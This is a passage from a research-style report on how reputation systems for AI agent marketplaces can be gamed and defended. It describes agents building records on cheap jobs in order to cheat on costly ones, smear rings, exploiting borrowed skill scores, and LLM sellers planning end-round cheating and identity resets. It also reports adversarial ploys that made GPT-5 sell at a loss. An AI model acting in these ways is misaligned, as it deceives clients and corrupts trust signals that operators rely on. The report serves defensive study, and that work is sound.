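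An operator that bans an agent for starting a smear should therefore also remove the false ratings and publish a correction. Agents that have dealt with the target themselves may be harder to fool than the agents in this study, which had to rely on messages and documents.

### Building a record in order to spend it

An agent can also earn influence honestly and then abuse it. Suppose an agent does 50 one-cent jobs well. Its Beta score, which starts from one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one, is then 51/52, or 0.98. If it goes on to cheat three clients on large jobs, its score falls only to 51/55, or 0.93.

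A forgetting factor makes the score react faster. If the system multiplies the old counts by 0.9 before adding each new rating, the same three bad ratings lower the score from 0.92 to 0.69. But the bad ratings fade too, and 12 more one-cent jobs bring the score back to 0.85. With or without forgetting, a one-cent job counts as much as a thousand-dollar job. Weighting ratings by the value of the job would help, as long as agents can't cheaply pay themselves for large jobs.

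Agents that cheat only some of the time are harder to catch. *DART* (2026) tested a reputation system for teams of agents in a simulation with three attackers. One attacker's reputation fell from 0.50 to 0.06 within two rounds of the attack, while the reputations of the two that mixed attacks with honest work fell more slowly. The task success rate dropped to 87.6% during the attack and recovered to 99.8% after the system isolated all three attackers.

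To find out whether sellers would think of such strategies themselves, Lei and colleagues asked GPT-4o sellers about their plans before each sale in their simulated market, without instructing them to cheat. Every seller planned to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. People do something similar. The researchers cite a finding that eBay sellers received 44% more negative feedback before they left the site.

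The sellers' conduct is stronger evidence than their plans. The number of low-quality products stayed between about 10 and 13 per round from the second round on. That shows no rush to cheat at the end, though sellers could have mislabelled more of those products then.

The researchers then let sellers back a claim with an $8 deposit. A seller made $4 on a high-quality product and $6 on a low-quality one sold as high quality. Buyers could pay $1 to challenge a claim, and the seller lost any deposit behind it if the challenge succeeded. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims backed by deposits, lying earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, so honesty pays better once p exceeds 25%. Deposits cut the average number of counterfeit sales from 45.8 to 14.0.

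Losing a deposit hurts a seller as much in the last round as in the first, whereas a bad rating hurts less by then. However, deposits made little difference to counterfeit sales when the researchers told sellers that they were in a price war. Deposits also work only if someone can establish the quality after the sale.

### Carrying standing from one skill to another

A record can also mislead when an agent earned it on a different kind of work. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) propose a separate score for each skill. They analysed published results for 14 agents that used seven apps, such as a phone and a payment service. The best overall agent had a success rate of 48.8%, and choosing the best agent for each app raised the rate to 54.2%. Part of this gain was guaranteed because they used the same results to choose the best agents and to measure their success.

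Separate scores leave little evidence for each skill, so a system may borrow from related ones:

score = (successes at this skill + β × successes at related skills) / (attempts at this skill + β × attempts at related skills)

β sets how much an attempt at a related task counts. With β = 0.1, an agent with six successes in ten phone tasks and ten successes in ten note-taking tasks scores (6 + 1)/(10 + 1), or 0.64, at phone tasks.

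Borrowing overrates an agent that has never tried a phone task. After one successful note-taking task, it scores (0 + 0.1)/(0 + 0.1) = 1. β cancels out, so making it smaller doesn't help, and neither does limiting how many easy tasks an agent may do. When Xia and Wang added an agent like this to the data, the system sent it all the phone tasks. The gap in skill between the best agent and the chosen one rose from 0 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1.

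They compared four defences:

- **Estimating β from the data** failed because honest agents that were good at note-taking really did tend to be good at phone tasks (a correlation of 0.86).
- **Capping the borrowed evidence** made no difference.
- **Flagging agents** with a perfect record at one skill and none at the other identified the attackers, but changed nothing unless the operator acted on the flag.
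- **Refusing to borrow** for any agent with no attempts at the skill in question reduced the gap to 0.

An attacker can get around the last defence by attempting one phone task and failing. Borrowing then resumes, but the failure counts in full, so ten easy successes would give the attacker a score of only 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The attacker needed 64 easy successes to win the phone tasks again after one failure, and 64 were not enough after two.

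This defence prevents newcomers to a skill from borrowing, although they would benefit from it most. The data couldn't show this drawback because the honest agents all had long records. The result also depends on programs checking every outcome. If clients supplied the ratings, one ally could report a successful phone task, and the attacker would be back at 1.

### Judging the answer as well as the record

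MiniRep, the system that Zhang and colleagues built for groups of agents answering the same question, limits how far a good record can carry a bad answer. It works in three steps:

1. It estimates the quality of each answer from its support among the other agents and from a small verifier model with 1.5 billion parameters. It also looks for signs of manipulation.
2. It adjusts each agent's past weight accordingly, limits the combined weight of agents that share a model, and lets seven of the ten agents decide the answer.
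3. It updates the agents' records, keeping long-term quality, recent quality and suspicious behaviour separate.

The researchers made three of the ten agents malicious and tried seven kinds of attack. In two of them, the attackers first earned a good reputation. The table gives average percentage scores for MiniRep and the best of seven other methods. The GoEmotions task is to identify which emotions a text expresses.

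| Task | Best rival, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best rival, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 59.3 | **66.8** | 54.4 | **62.0** |
| HumanEval Pro (programming) | **79.5** | 77.8 | 77.9 | **78.2** |
| GoEmotions, exact answers | 21.5 | **21.8** | 19.6 | **21.2** |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | **36.4** | 34.4 | **34.9** | 33.9 |

On MATH, MiniRep beat every rival in 84 of 112 attack conditions. But its lead was 7.5 points without an attack and 7.6 with one, so most of the benefit seems to come from combining mathematical answers better in general. The two attacks in which agents behave well at first test resistance to manipulation more directly. On programming problems, MiniRep beat the best rival by one to three problems in a hundred in five of eight such conditions, and tied in two.

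All the methods processed the same stored answers, so the attackers could not adjust to MiniRep's checks. The system also needs information about which agents share a model, which an open platform may not be able to get.

### Do agents notice a source that lies?

A population would need fewer defences if its agents could work out for themselves whom to trust. Anthropic's test, described earlier, measured whether an agent could do this when one of its four sources was a liar. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it couldn't observe. The sources' reports partly overlapped, so the liar would eventually contradict an honest source.

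Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules: trust every report equally, or drop a source once two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to perfect detection. The Sonnet models fell to 62% accuracy, while Mythos 5 held at about 85%. At 62%, an agent choosing between two routes would do only a little better than by tossing a coin.

Capture can involve more than one liar. If three of the four sources had told the same lie, as Alice's auditors did, the rule of dropping any source that two others contradict would have removed the honest one. An agent in that position needs evidence from outside the group, such as the result of its own last dealing with each source.

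### Making raters earn their influence

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed a rule that bounds the damage attackers can do without needing to identify them. It applies to systems that use other people's ratings to predict whether a user will like something. A new rater can barely move the prediction, and it gains influence only when its ratings bring predictions closer to what the user later reports.

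For example, suppose the system predicts a 50% chance that a service will satisfy a buyer, and would normally raise this to 80% after a "good" rating. A simple version of the limiter gives each new rater a credit of 0.01, so a new rater's "good" rating moves the prediction 1% of the way to 80%, from 50% to 50.3%. The buyer then tries the service. The prediction's error is the squared difference between it and the outcome, which is 1 if the buyer is satisfied and 0 if not.

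- If the buyer is satisfied, the full step would have reduced the error from 0.25 to 0.04. The rater gains 0.01 × 0.21, and its credit rises to 0.0121.
- If not, the full step would have increased the error from 0.25 to 0.64. The rater loses 0.01 × 0.39, and its credit falls to 0.0061.

In similar cases, each correct rating multiplies a rater's credit by 1.21, and each wrong rating multiplies it by 0.61. A rater that is always right reaches full influence (a credit of 1) after 25 ratings, and one that is right 80% of the time typically needs about 86.

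A rater can do no more harm than the credit it holds, and it gains credit only by reducing errors by at least as much. An agent that starts with a credit of 0.01, builds it up to 0.5 and then starts lying has already improved the predictions by at least 0.49, so its net damage is at most 0.01. A hundred fake accounts can do a total net damage of at most 1, which is the error from one completely confident wrong prediction. Copying the current score adds no credit, because it doesn't change the prediction.

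*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, a 2008 summary by Resnick and Sami, shows that this protection discards some information from honest raters. To keep the same limit on damage with 10,000 fake accounts, the operator would have to start each rater at 0.0001. The rater that is right 80% of the time would then need about 172 ratings to reach full influence. Resnick and Sami prove that any system with this kind of guarantee must discard a similar amount of honest information, and that none can be useful against an unlimited number of fake accounts. A later paper, *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, proposes a system for users who must decide whether to deal with one another. It limits the damage from each malicious user, and the loss to each user doesn't grow with the number of users.

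The limiter depends on feedback that the attackers don't control. The buyer has to try some of the rated services and report honestly on them, or the operator has to check a sample. If the raters' allies supplied this feedback, a ring could award itself credit. The limiter also has to record the order of the ratings so it can measure how much each one changed the prediction.

The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of a rating, and Resnick and Sami note that an attacker could still choose ratings that distort the system's later predictions. An agent could also build a reputation by rating one-cent services accurately, then use it to skew the score of a thousand-dollar service, unless the operator weights each error by the money at stake.

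### What would settle the question

The published attacks on Microsoft's realistic platform are individual cases. The simulations are easier to repeat, but most of their attackers followed a fixed plan. Researchers could combine the two approaches by running many copies of an open platform whose agents differ in known ways, and randomly assigning attacks and defences to the copies.

They could then measure how much the target's score differs from its score in the copies without an attack, how long the change lasts after the attackers leave, and what resources the attack requires. In the same runs, they could count how many honest newcomers a defence keeps from getting work.

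The attackers should know the defence and have time to adapt to it, because a list of familiar attacks poorly predicts what a determined agent will find. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) automatically generated about 30,000 negotiating ploys. Some led GPT-5 to sell at a loss, which it never did in 1,000 games against an ordinary copy of itself.

Researchers should also vary the size of the population. If three or four attackers can take over the scores of 10,000 agents as easily as those of 100, a larger population offers no protection. If the number of attackers needed rises with the population, an operator could estimate the cost of running that many and keep the value of a high score below it.
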